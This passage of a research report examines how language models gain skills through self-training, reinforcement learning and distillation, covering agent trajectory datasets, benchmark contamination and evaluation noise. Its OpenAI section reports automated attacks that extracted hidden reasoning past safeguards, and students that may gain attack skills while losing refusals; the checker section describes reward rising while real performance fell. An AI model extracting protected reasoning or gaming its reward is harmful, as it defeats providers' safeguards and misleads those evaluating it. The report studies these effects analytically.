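Zelikman and colleagues took inspiration from expert iteration, which Thomas Anthony and colleagues introduced in 2017. In that method, a fast "apprentice" model learns to imitate a slower, stronger "expert", and the improved apprentice then replaces the expert for the next round. STaR uses a fixed answer key in place of the expert.

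### R1-Zero, R1 and the specialist models

DeepSeek's R1-Zero used many more rounds. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and that simple programs checked the final answers or ran the code. Training made answers that scored above their group's average more likely and the others less likely, so the model also learned from its failures. It generated 8,192 answers at a time and trained on them in 16 steps before generating more, so its 10,400 training steps amounted to about 650 rounds. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

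OpenAI's o1 had already reached 79.2%, so R1-Zero did not advance the state of the art on this test. o1 is the better example of generated data doing that. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, credit o1 with showing that large-scale reinforcement learning teaches models to reason at length. OpenAI has not published how much compute o1's attempts took.

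R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek turned some of them into a few thousand examples in a conversational style and used them to start R1's training. After a round of reinforcement learning, the resulting checkpoint generated the reasoning traces for R1's dataset. V3's base model, fine-tuned on that dataset, scored only about 4 points higher on AIME than the checkpoint. A single round of selection therefore added little compared with the 62 points that reinforcement learning had added to R1-Zero's score.

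DeepSeek has since made this kind of transfer a regular step. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes distilling reasoning from an early R1-series model into V3's chat version. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company trained specialists from one base model for mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, coding agents and search agents. The specialists then generated the training data for a general model. That model scored marginally below each specialist in that specialist's field, and further reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap.

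In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on-policy distillation from the specialists replaced this final mixed round of reinforcement learning. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar process with four specialists, each trained with 16 attempts per prompt. Because the new ability comes from the specialists' reinforcement learning, counting only the compute used to distil them underestimates the compute needed to gain it.

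### How far repeated rounds go

In most of the small experiments published in 2026, models soon stopped improving. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy at writing spreadsheet formulas rose from 70.1% to 74.9% in three rounds and then levelled off. In *ImProver 2* (2026), a model trained on its own filtered attempts at restructuring formal proofs made most of its improvement in the first two or three rounds, and some later rounds made it worse.

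Running out of useful problems may explain much of this. *Better, Faster* (2026) tested STaR and a similar method on medical questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Scores rose and then fell within five rounds, perhaps because the model overfitted to easy problems. With a method that collected more hard examples, scores kept rising, though by less each round. *RemoteZero* (2026), which trains models to reason about geographic images, found that gains had nearly stopped by the sixth round on a fixed set of questions but continued when the researchers doubled the set each round.

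However, more problems don't guarantee broader ability. In *SWE-growth* (2026), increasing the number of source tasks from 101 to 1,000 raised the score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, from 32.0% to 33.3%. But the score on TerminalBench, which tests command-line work, fell from 17.5% to 16.1%.

Some training loops use the model's own judgment instead of an outside checker. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tests this on logic puzzles. A 1-billion-parameter model improved only from 7.8% to 8.4%, while a 12-billion-parameter model came close to a 27-billion-parameter model's score. The paper estimates that a model must start at about 30% accuracy for its judgments to help more than their errors harm. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that the possible gain depends on how much better models are at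 judging answers than at producing them. Once training closes that gap, further progress needs new data or a better signal.

Results from the largest published run are more encouraging. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes four weeks of reinforcement learning in which the model made more than 100 million attempts. Reflection saw "no sign of a plateau" as it added compute, though it chose the tests itself, and gains could still level off in a longer run. But the small experiments can't rule out continued progress at this scale, since most of them used small models and few problems.

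### Why harder problems lower the leverage ratio

If a teacher solves a problem with probability p, it needs 1/p attempts on average for each correct answer. The table applies this to a teacher the size of R1 and a dataset of 100,000 correct answers with 10,000 tokens each. The figures are illustrative and assume that failed attempts are as long as correct ones.

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts per correct answer | Generation compute (FLOP) | Leverage ratio |
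|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 100% | 1 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 44,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 7.4 × 10²⁰ | 4,400 |
| 1% | 100 | 7.4 × 10²¹ | 440 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 7.4 × 10²² | 44 |

A developer trying to catch up can use problems that the teacher nearly always solves, but a developer trying to advance has to use problems that even the best model usually fails, so each correct solution takes more attempts. Attempts also tend to get longer as reasoning improves. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports a training run in which the average answer grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens in 320 steps, so each attempt needed about ten times as much compute.

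Reinforcement learning that compares answers within a group can waste even more. As Gholipour and colleagues explain, the model learns nothing from a group if every answer gets the same score. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time and each group has 16 attempts, all 16 fail in 85% of groups. At a success rate of 0.1%, all 16 fail in 98% of groups.

### Generation's share of reinforcement learning compute

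Generating attempts usually takes most of the chip time in reinforcement learning. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of each step's time. In their own tests, the share was 49% for relatively short answers and 58% for longer reasoning. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation takes 70% of computing resources when answers can run to 16,000 tokens.

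Developers divide their hardware in similar proportions. The table uses figures from *Olmo 3* (2025), *FlashNext-RL* (2026) and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026).

| Training run | Generating attempts | Training on them | Share generating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 20 servers | 8 servers | 71% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 7 servers | 2 servers | 78% |
| FlashNext-RL | 24 chips | 8 chips | 75% |
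| Instella-MoE | 16 chips | 8 chips | 67% |

The training servers for the smaller Olmo model were often idle. After adjusting for that idle time, the model's developers estimate that generation used about 14 times as much compute as training, or 93% of the total.

Generation's share is much lower when measured in FLOP, because generation leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Training on a token takes three times the FLOP of generating it, so if the model trains once on every attempt, generation accounts for only a quarter of the total. Discarding attempts raises that share, to 57% if the developer trains on only a quarter of them.

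### Where the checker fails

Reliable automatic checkers exist mainly for mathematics, code and formal logic. For general questions, DeepSeek trained R1 partly with reward models that predict which answers people will prefer. In one test, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning.

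For V4, DeepSeek replaced these reward models with written rubrics and had the model grade its own answers, using reinforcement learning to train both its answering and its grading. *DeepSeek-V4* calls the resulting scores highly robust, but a model that grades its own work may overlook the same mistakes it makes when answering.

A checker's small error rate matters most on hard problems. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right 10% of the time, 31% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it is right 1% of the time, 83% are wrong. Even a perfect answer key can let bad reasoning through, because guessing on a five-choice question succeeds 20% of the time. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling at higher temperatures produced correct answers with faulty reasoning more often, and that training on them made the model worse.

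Selection also reduces variety. In the earlier example with two methods, the weaker method's share falls from 50% to 6% after two rounds. The model becomes less likely to solve any problems that only that method can solve. *RemoteZero* attributes its plateau mainly to a lack of variety in the data. New problems can restore some variety.

### Workloads for catching up and for advancing

The table compares three published projects. The token counts for R1-Zero and Beam are assumptions, so their compute figures are rough estimates.

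| Project | Tokens per attempt | Generation compute (FLOP) | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's dataset, used to teach smaller models | 5,355 (reported average) | 3.2 × 10²⁰ to 6 × 10²¹ | 530 to 10,300 |
| R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts | 8,000 (assumed) | 3 × 10²¹ | 1,000 |
| Beam's 100 million attempts | 10,000 (assumed) | 5 × 10²² | 70 |

The larger projects look more demanding when measured in chip time. R1-Zero's training took 101,000 GPU-hours, about 4% of V3's pretraining. Reflection used about 10,500 GB300 chips for four weeks, or up to 7 million chip-hours. That is about two and a half times the chip-hours of V3's entire training, on much faster chips. DeepSeek-V3.2's post-training budget exceeded 10% of its pretraining cost, but that budget covers model updates as well as generation.

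For models pretrained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, matching a teacher's reasoning takes an estimated 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP of generation, and surpassing it now takes an estimated 10²² to 10²³ FLOP or more. Nobody has established that this requirement grows in proportion to pretraining compute, but if it does, a model pretrained with 100 times as much compute would need 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP of generation to surpass its teacher.

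The boundary is uncertain because R1-Zero made a very large gain with an estimated 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, at a time when few developers had tried this kind of training. None of the three projects moved the overall frontier, so doing so could take more compute. A developer can generate a dataset for catching up in one batch with a fixed teacher, but repeated rounds of improvement require retraining the model before each new batch.

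## Transferring narrow skills and agent behaviour

A developer who wants only one ability from a stronger model can often get much of it from a few thousand examples. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that a developer can target specific skills by choosing which prompts to send and how many. Much of the public evidence comes from software agents, models that read code, run commands and edit files until they finish a task.

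### Why one skill takes less data

General ability covers thousands of subjects, and an example from one subject barely helps with most of the others. Facts are the extreme case, since learning the capital of Tanzania doesn't help a student name the capital of Peru. Fixing a bug, by contrast, nearly always takes the same steps: find the relevant code, reproduce the fault, change the code and run the tests. A few hundred examples let the student practise each step hundreds of times. The base model's pretraining usually included a lot of code too, so the examples don't have to teach programming from scratch.

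The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well* describes a 3-billion-parameter model that solved 123 of 128 problems from programming contests held after its training ended. It performed about as well on competition mathematics as models at least 200 times its size, but scored far below them on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Sina's researchers conclude that logical reasoning relies on a few patterns that fit in a small model, while broad knowledge needs a large one. Their training combined fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-distillation, so the result doesn't show how few examples a skill needs.

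A narrow skill can still take a large dataset. *Context as a Tool* (2025) describes selecting 20,000 examples to teach a coding agent mainly to manage the growing record of its own work. That is several times as many as other projects used to teach bug fixing as a whole.

### What an agent trajectory contains

An agent works in a loop instead of giving one reply to one prompt, as in a question-and-answer example. Software called a scaffold gives the model tools, such as a file editor and a command line. The model writes its reasoning and an action, the scaffold carries out the action, and the model reads the result before choosing its next action. The trajectory records all of this, from the task description to the final patch, which lists the lines of code to add and delete.

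Trajectories are often 32,000 tokens or more, according to *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026). The teacher writes only part of that text, and the rest is file contents, error messages and test output. *R2E-Gym* (2025) describes fine-tuning students on the agent's thoughts and actions, which are the parts a student has to produce itself.

The tools return useful results only if the project's code runs with the right versions of its dependencies. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) prepared 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects. Setting up the working environments took about 200 hours of human labour and 10,000 CPU core-hours, and the files took up 6 terabytes.

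In return, the developer can check the agent's work automatically. Each SWE-Gym task comes from a problem reported in a real project and includes tests for the fix. The developer runs these tests on the agent's patch and discards trajectories that fail. The usual benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, also uses tests to check patches. It has 500 tasks from 12 Python projects, and people have checked that each one is solvable. An agent solves a task if its patch makes the failing tests pass without breaking any others.

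### SWE-Gym and SWE-smith

Pan and colleagues collected 491 successful trajectories. GPT-4o produced 424 of them, although it solved only about 5% to 9% of the tasks in each round of attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the other 67 in a single pass over an easier subset of the tasks, of which it solved 29%. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter chat version of Qwen2.5-Coder on these trajectories raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%. The score was still rising with the number of trajectories, and the researchers stopped at 491 mainly because of their compute budget.

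In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) found a cheaper way to create tasks. They put bugs into working code, for example by having a model rewrite a function or a program delete a condition, and kept each bug that broke an existing test. All the tasks from one project could share an environment. The team made about 50,000 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then made 17,906 attempts at a selection of the tasks and succeeded in 36% of them. The team kept at most three successful trajectories per task, which left 5,016 trajectories.

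The table compares students built on the same Qwen2.5-Coder model, which scored about 7% before training.

| Project | Trajectories | Teacher | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 491 | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.6 |
| Yang and colleagues, small run | 500 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o | 28.2 |
| *R2E-Gym* | 3,321 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4 |
| Yang and colleagues, full run | 5,016 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.2 |

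In the SWE-smith experiments, the first 500 trajectories added 21 points, and using ten times as many from a better teacher added another 12. The difference in results between the two smallest datasets may also come from the teachers, since Claude attempted four-fifths of the tasks in the small SWE-smith run and GPT-4o wrote 86% of SWE-Gym's trajectories. But the projects also used different tasks and scaffolds.

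With the same scaffold as the SWE-smith student, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58.2%, so distillation closed about 65% of the gap. When the student submitted a patch without hitting a limit on steps or cost, it was right 60% of the time, compared with 63% for Claude, though this may overstate its ability because the tasks it finished were probably easier. The student hit a limit in 53% of its failures, and more than a quarter of its runs contained a sequence of at least ten repeated actions, compared with under 4% of Claude's. This looks like exposure bias, because a teacher that seldom gets stuck gives the student few examples of how to recover.

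Yang and colleagues found that hard tasks were no better for training than easy ones. They trained students on sets of 500 trajectories at four levels of difficulty, and the scores ranged from 10.8% to 13.6% with no clear trend. Claude solved 59% of the easy tasks and 17% of the hard ones, so a developer who chose easy tasks would need less than a third as many attempts to collect the same number of solutions. In LIMO's mathematics experiments, however, training on harder problems gave better results.

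One result from SWE-Gym suggests that the teacher contributed more than practice with the tools. Pan and colleagues had their trained student attempt the tasks, then retrained the base model on the student's 868 successes together with the original 491 trajectories. The score on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 easier tasks, fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. If practice were all that mattered, the student's own successes should have helped. Another possible explanation for the drop is that these successes came mostly from easy tasks, since both teams found that too many repeated solutions to easy tasks can make a student worse.

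Later projects use much the same method with newer teachers. *SWE-Next* (2026) describes about 3,700 selected trajectories from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini. *SWE-Dev* (2025), which tested up to 16,639 trajectories, reports that larger students benefit more from additional data.

### LIMI's 78 examples

*LIMI* (2025) extends the argument of LIMA and LIMO to agents and makes the strongest claim for small datasets. Fine-tuning GLM-4.5, a large open model, on 78 examples raised its score on AgencyBench, a test of agent work, from 45.1% to 73.5%. The paper also reports that the model's average over a wider group of tests rose from 43.0% to 57.2%.

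That average includes AgencyBench, so it is poor evidence that the improvement carries over to other tests. For the smaller GLM-4.5-Air, for example, the reported average rose by 5.8 points, from 33.2% to 39.0%, but the mean on the other seven tests rose by only 0.8 points, from 40.2% to 41.0%. The model improved on four of the seven, stayed level on one and got slightly worse on two.

GLM-4.5 could also do nearly half of AgencyBench before the extra training. The 78 examples raised its score by 28 points, probably by changing how it approached long tasks, for instance by making it more persistent. That change can be valuable to users, but the gain doesn't show that 78 examples could give a weaker model the same ability.

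### Ai2's repository agents

Shen and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), removed the need for tests. They pick a function at random and tell the teacher, in vague terms, that it has a certain kind of problem. The teacher explores the code and writes a patch, P₁, and then a description of the change. In a second run, the teacher sees only the description and writes another patch, P₂. The check is the share of the first patch's lines that reappear in the second:

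r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|

If the first patch has ten lines and the second reproduces six of them, r is 0.6, which passes a threshold of 0.5. Neither patch has to be correct. The researchers found that stricter checking made little difference to the student, and they argue that a trajectory is useful mainly because it shows how to interpret an instruction, navigate a codebase and turn an intention into code. s1's reasoning traces were also useful despite being partly wrong, which fits this argument.

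The 32-billion-parameter student scored 49.5% on SWE-bench Verified with 32,000 tokens of context and 54.2% with 64,000. The reported total cost of beating earlier fully open projects was about $2,000, including data generation and training. That is an estimated 57 times cheaper than reaching the same score with SWE-smith's method and 26 times cheaper than with SkyRL, a reinforcement learning project. These multiples come from curves fitted to the results, so they are less certain than the costs.

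The method can also specialize a student in one codebase. A student trained on about 8,000 trajectories from Django, a widely used web framework, matched its teacher on Django tasks at a cost of about $1,300, while training on twice as many trajectories from other projects was not enough to match it. Training stores some of Django's structure and conventions in the student's parameters, whereas the teacher has to learn them from the files it reads in each run. A student can therefore surpass its teacher on one codebase without being a better programmer in general. Shen and colleagues still expect the teacher's performance to largely limit the student's overall performance, and think that progress at the frontier may require reinforcement learning.

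The researchers gave the teacher an example from SWE-bench Verified to show it how to write a task description. They say that no information about the benchmark's bugs entered the training data, but practice on descriptions in the same style could still improve the student's score on the benchmark.

### The compute behind 491 trajectories

Pan and colleagues published enough detail to estimate SWE-Gym's generation compute. Their 491 successful trajectories averaged 18,578 tokens, or 9.1 million in total, and the 5,557 failed attempts averaged 17,218 tokens, or 95.7 million in total. The teachers' attempts therefore contained about 105 million tokens, more than eleven times as many as the researchers kept.

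An agent also sends its whole record back to the model at every turn. If a trajectory has L tokens spread evenly over n turns, the model processes L/n tokens on the first turn, 2L/n on the second and so on:

L/n × (1 + 2 + … + n) = L(n + 1)/2

SWE-Gym's successful trajectories had about 19 turns, so rereading the earlier tokens at each turn multiplies the tokens processed by about ten. Caching, which stores the intermediate results for earlier tokens, can avoid most of this. The figure depends on how much the providers cached, so the table gives both extremes. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the sizes of their models secret, so the table assumes a teacher with 37 billion active parameters, like R1, pretrained on 15 trillion tokens.

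| Tokens counted | Total processed | Generation compute (FLOP) | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trajectories, each token once | 9.1 million | 6.8 × 10¹⁷ | 4.9 million |
| All attempts, each token once | 105 million | 7.8 × 10¹⁸ | 430,000 |
| All attempts, with full rereading | 1.05 billion | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ | 43,000 |

Even the last estimate is a quarter of what R1 would have needed to write DeepSeek's 800,000 examples once. It is somewhat low for a case without caching, because the longest runs have both more turns and more text to reread at each turn. For example, the teacher would have to process about 5 million tokens to produce a 100-turn trajectory of 100,000 tokens.

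Training the student took at most 8.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, assuming the maximum of five passes over the data. For a project this small, preparing the environments may be a bigger obstacle than either amount of compute.

### OpenAI's study of hidden reasoning

A customer who distils a commercial agent can usually see its actions and their results, but only a summary of its reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal study of how much difference the full reasoning makes. The students all started from the same pretrained model, and trained either on the teacher's exact reasoning traces or on the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions that users normally see. The teacher's tasks were in programming and defensive cybersecurity, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), which dates OpenAI's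 post to 20 November 2026.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* and IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* both report that, after supervised fine-tuning, students that had seen the exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. OpenAI then trained the students further with reinforcement learning. OKDiario reports that, after this training, the exact-trace student led only when it could use the largest compute budget tested while working on a task, and the other student did better at smaller budgets.

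This may be because reinforcement learning let both students develop their own ways of reasoning, which made the teacher's less important. A student that had copied long traces might also need a large budget to finish its reasoning. Either way, the visible record of an agent's work seems to substitute well for its hidden reasoning in many cases, perhaps because the commands and their results already show much of the method.

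OpenAI presents the study as support for protecting reasoning traces, and it has an interest in showing that its safeguards matter. The findings suggest that this protection could slow a distiller who has little compute for reinforcement learning, or limit one who can run the student at length. They give less reason to expect the protection to stop the transfer altogether. Automated attacks have also got past it. In OpenAI's tests, they recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra's.

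OpenAI also warns that a student trained on many harmless coding and defensive security answers may learn skills that apply to attacks. Finding a flaw requires understanding unfamiliar code and testing how it behaves, whether the goal is to repair the flaw or exploit it. A provider that refuses only harmful requests would not prevent this, because every request could be legitimate. The student also might not learn the teacher's refusals.

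Comparing the two groups of students measures only the extra effect of exact traces. To measure the whole spillover, researchers would also need to compare the students with the undistilled model, and with one given the same amount of training on unrelated material. Skills don't always carry over even between similar tasks, such as code repair and command-line work in the *SWE-growth* experiments.

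Any spillover would matter because coding was a main target of the extraction campaigns that Anthropic reported in early 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, Anthropic later counted more than 180 million messages in five months.

### Losses outside the trained skill

All of a model's abilities share the same parameters, so fine-tuning on one skill can weaken the others. Some of the earlier chatbots lost factual accuracy this way, and Thinking Machines Lab's model got worse at following instructions.

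Researchers who checked for losses in agent experiments have mostly found small ones. Yang and colleagues trained their finished 32-billion-parameter agent on another 700 trajectories from SymPy, a mathematics library. Its score on recent SymPy tasks rose from 33.3% to 42.4%, while its general performance dropped slightly. The SymPy test had only 22 tasks, so the agent solved about two more than before. They measured general performance on software engineering too, so their results would not show a loss in, say, medical knowledge or conversation.

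Training sometimes makes a student worse at part of the skill it is learning. After training on SWE-Gym's trajectories, the 32-billion-parameter student solved nearly three times as many tasks, but the share of its attempts that left the code unchanged rose from 9.5% to 13.8%.

These losses may not matter to a developer who wants a specialist, since the original model is still available for everything else. But a developer adding a skill to a general assistant has to limit them, for example by mixing general examples into the training data.

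### Why a general score can miss a narrow gain

Suppose an index is the plain average of 20 tests, one of which is SWE-bench Verified. SWE-smith's 33.4-point gain on that test would raise the index by only 1.7 points. If the student also lost 2 points on each of the other 19 tests, the index would fall by 0.2 points, even though the model had become a far better software agent. An index with no software test would reflect only the losses.

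VibeThinker-3B is similarly uneven. It performs close to the best models in programming contests but much worse on tests of knowledge. Its average score would not be an accurate measure of either ability, so anyone watching for a particular dangerous skill has to test for it directly.

Even a benchmark for the right skill can be too broad to reveal a narrow improvement. The 22 SymPy tasks are part of SWE-bench Verified, so solving two more of them would raise a model's score on all 500 tasks by 0.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs.

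## Benchmark gains that overstate what the student learned

A higher benchmark score can overstate how much the student improved. The student may have been trained on the test questions, or its developer may have tuned it to a familiar test. On a small test, the rise may also be due to chance.

### Reworded test questions in the training data

Contamination means that test questions are in the training data. Developers usually check for it by looking for long strings of words that appear in both. This check can miss accidental contamination in generated text, because a teacher model whose pretraining data included the test may restate a question in new words.

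Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, measured how much training on reworded test questions can raise a model's score. They had a strong model reword the questions from three public tests, confirmed that string matching no longer flagged them, and fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter models on the reworded versions.

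| Test | Score before (%) | Score after training on reworded questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM8k (grade-school mathematics) | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 36.0 | 81.1 |

After training on a dataset made up entirely of reworded test questions, a far weaker model appeared to beat GPT-4, which scored 67.0% on HumanEval. This is an extreme case, since no ordinary training set consists only of such questions.

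The team then searched real datasets and found reworded versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 tasks (12.8%) in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming examples that text-davinci-003 wrote using Alpaca's self-instruct procedure. One task is to write a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n, which a teacher might well generate as a beginner's exercise even if it had never been trained on HumanEval. A student that can solve 30% of the tasks without memorisation would score about 39% if it also memorised those 21. The team also found reworded versions of 18.9% of HumanEval's tasks in a sample of human-written public code.

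Deleting the affected questions from the test may not be enough to correct the score. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues fine-tuned models on items that had the same content as test questions but different wording (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026). Scores also rose on questions from the same test that the models had not trained on, but not on related tests. Training on items that only resembled the test questions did not have this effect.

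The base model may also have memorised a test before distillation begins. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could accurately complete more than half of the questions in MATH-500 after seeing the first 60% of each one. Given 80% of each question, it answered 63.8% correctly. Many of the reasoning students started from Qwen2.5 models, so fine-tuning that brings out existing abilities could also bring out memorised answers.

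### GSM1k and fitting to a familiar test

One way to detect these problems is to write a new test that closely matches the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8k, which has been public since 2021, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Their company, Scale AI, paid people about $180,000 to write and check the new problems without help from language models.

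GSM1k is a set of math problems modeled on GSM8k. Its writers saw three GSM8k problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed a set number of steps. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. The team then removed more problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k, which left 1,205 of the original 2,108 problems.

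GSM8k and GSM1k seem very similar in difficulty. Annotators who tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems. Harder problems are therefore unlikely to explain why a model scores lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k.

| Model | GSM8k (%) | GSM1k (%) | Drop (points) |
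|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |
| phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat version | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
| phi-1.5 | 32.4 | 27.4 | 5.1 |
| Phi-3-mini, short-context version | 78.8 | 74.8 | 4.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.1 | 36.4 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7 | 83.5 | −3.8 |

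All six Phi models' scores dropped, by 1.1 to 6.3 points. Microsoft trained these models heavily on generated text, but the scores of Mistral's smaller models also dropped consistently, so the results don't show that synthetic data caused the drops. The size of a drop also depends on the prompt. With a different set of worked examples, phi-2's drop was 3.4 points instead of 6.3.

Memorisation explains only part of the pattern. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8k's text tended to have larger drops in score, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also collect training data that resembles the test, or release whichever version of a model scores best on it.

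The leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop. They may have learned to solve such problems well enough that having seen the old ones didn't raise their scores. Even phi-2 kept 89% of its score, so most of its measured ability was real.

### How much luck matters on 30 problems

The 30 problems of AIME 2024 leave a lot of room for luck. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, a project that tests models on newly released contests, estimate the variance of a score as p(1 − p)/N, where p is the share of correct answers and N is the number of answers. For a model that scores 50% in a single run, the standard error is:

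√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.091, or 9.1 percentage points

For a model that scores around 50% on one run, the 95% range is about 32% to 68%. The standard error of the difference between two such models is 12.9 points, so one has to lead by about 25 points before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured part of this noise. They ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds, the largest on AIME and another small contest. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed its AIME score by up to 8 points.

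They recommend averaging at least ten runs. This removes most of the noise from seeds, but not the noise from which 30 problems the contest included. For example, R1's smallest student averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points across seeds. The formula gives a standard error of 8.3 points for one run, counting both sources of noise. Averaging ten runs reduces that only to about 6.9 points, because every run uses the same problems. Some of the remaining error cancels when comparing two models on the same test.

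Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under the same conditions, averaging ten runs on AIME 2024 and on the following year's contest.

| Starting model | Further training | AIME 2024, before and after (%) | AIME 2025, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's 1.5B student | Reinforcement learning (Open-RS2) | 28.7 → 31.3 | 22.3 → 22.7 |
| R1's 1.5B student | Reinforcement learning (DeepScaleR) | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 |
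| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning (LIMR) | 20.7 → 30.7 | 8.7 → 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat version | s1.1's reasoning traces | 12.3 → 19.0 | 7.3 → 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat version | OpenThinker's reasoning traces | 12.3 → 30.5 | 7.3 → 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat version | OpenThinker2's reasoning traces | 12.3 → 53.0 | 7.3 → 41.0 |

The Open-RS models showed no statistically significant improvement in the retest, despite originally reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. LIMR gained 10 points on the 2024 contest but none on the 2025 one. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's traces, however, produced large gains in both years.

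DeepScaleR improved in both years, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning generally fails. Many of the other reinforcement learning runs started from a student that had already learned to reason at length, which left less to gain. Distilled students can also overfit. OpenThinker2 beat the original OpenThinker on AIME but scored lower on MATH-500 (81.6% against 88.3%), which Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute to the choice of training data.

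### Gains on problems published after training

The best counter-evidence comes from contests held after a student's training ended. The two AIME 2025 exams took place on 6 and 12 February 2025, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on distilling language agents. DeepSeek had released the students it distilled from R1 in January, so it can't have trained them on those problems.

| Student | Gain over base model, AIME 2024 | Gain over base model, AIME 2025 |
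|---|---|---|
| R1's 1.5B student | 11.3 → 28.7 (+17.4) | 5.7 → 22.3 (+16.6) |
| R1's 7B student | 20.7 → 52.3 (+31.6) | 8.7 → 39.0 (+30.3) |

These figures also come from Hochlehnert and colleagues' retest. Both students scored lower on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one, perhaps because it was harder or because the 2024 problems had leaked into training data. Balunovic and colleagues found strong signs of such leaks for many leading models. But the base models' scores fell by almost as much, so the gain from distillation barely changed.

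Some of the gain came about because the students could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, while the base models were limited to 4,096.

### Factual accuracy and unfamiliar tasks

Tests on new mathematics problems don't measure factual accuracy, where the results are worse. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) finds that R1's students made far more errors than ordinary chat models of the same sizes on three tests of false statements. The comparison is unfair to the two smallest Qwen students, because DeepSeek built them from mathematics models and the paper compares them with general ones. This problem doesn't affect the Llama student or the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) finds that learning to reason at length improved factual accuracy in some models but not in others.

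Students may also answer when they should decline. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled reasoning models declined only 8.15% of questions about events after their training data ended. They agreed with stereotypes more often than ordinary chat models did, but protected private information better.

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can damage what a model already knows. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a model to place invented cities with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", in Greece. The model then made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. This didn't happen when the invented places had code-like names, which suggests that new facts interfere with similar old ones. A teacher's answers could do the same kind of damage if they contain facts that are new to the student.

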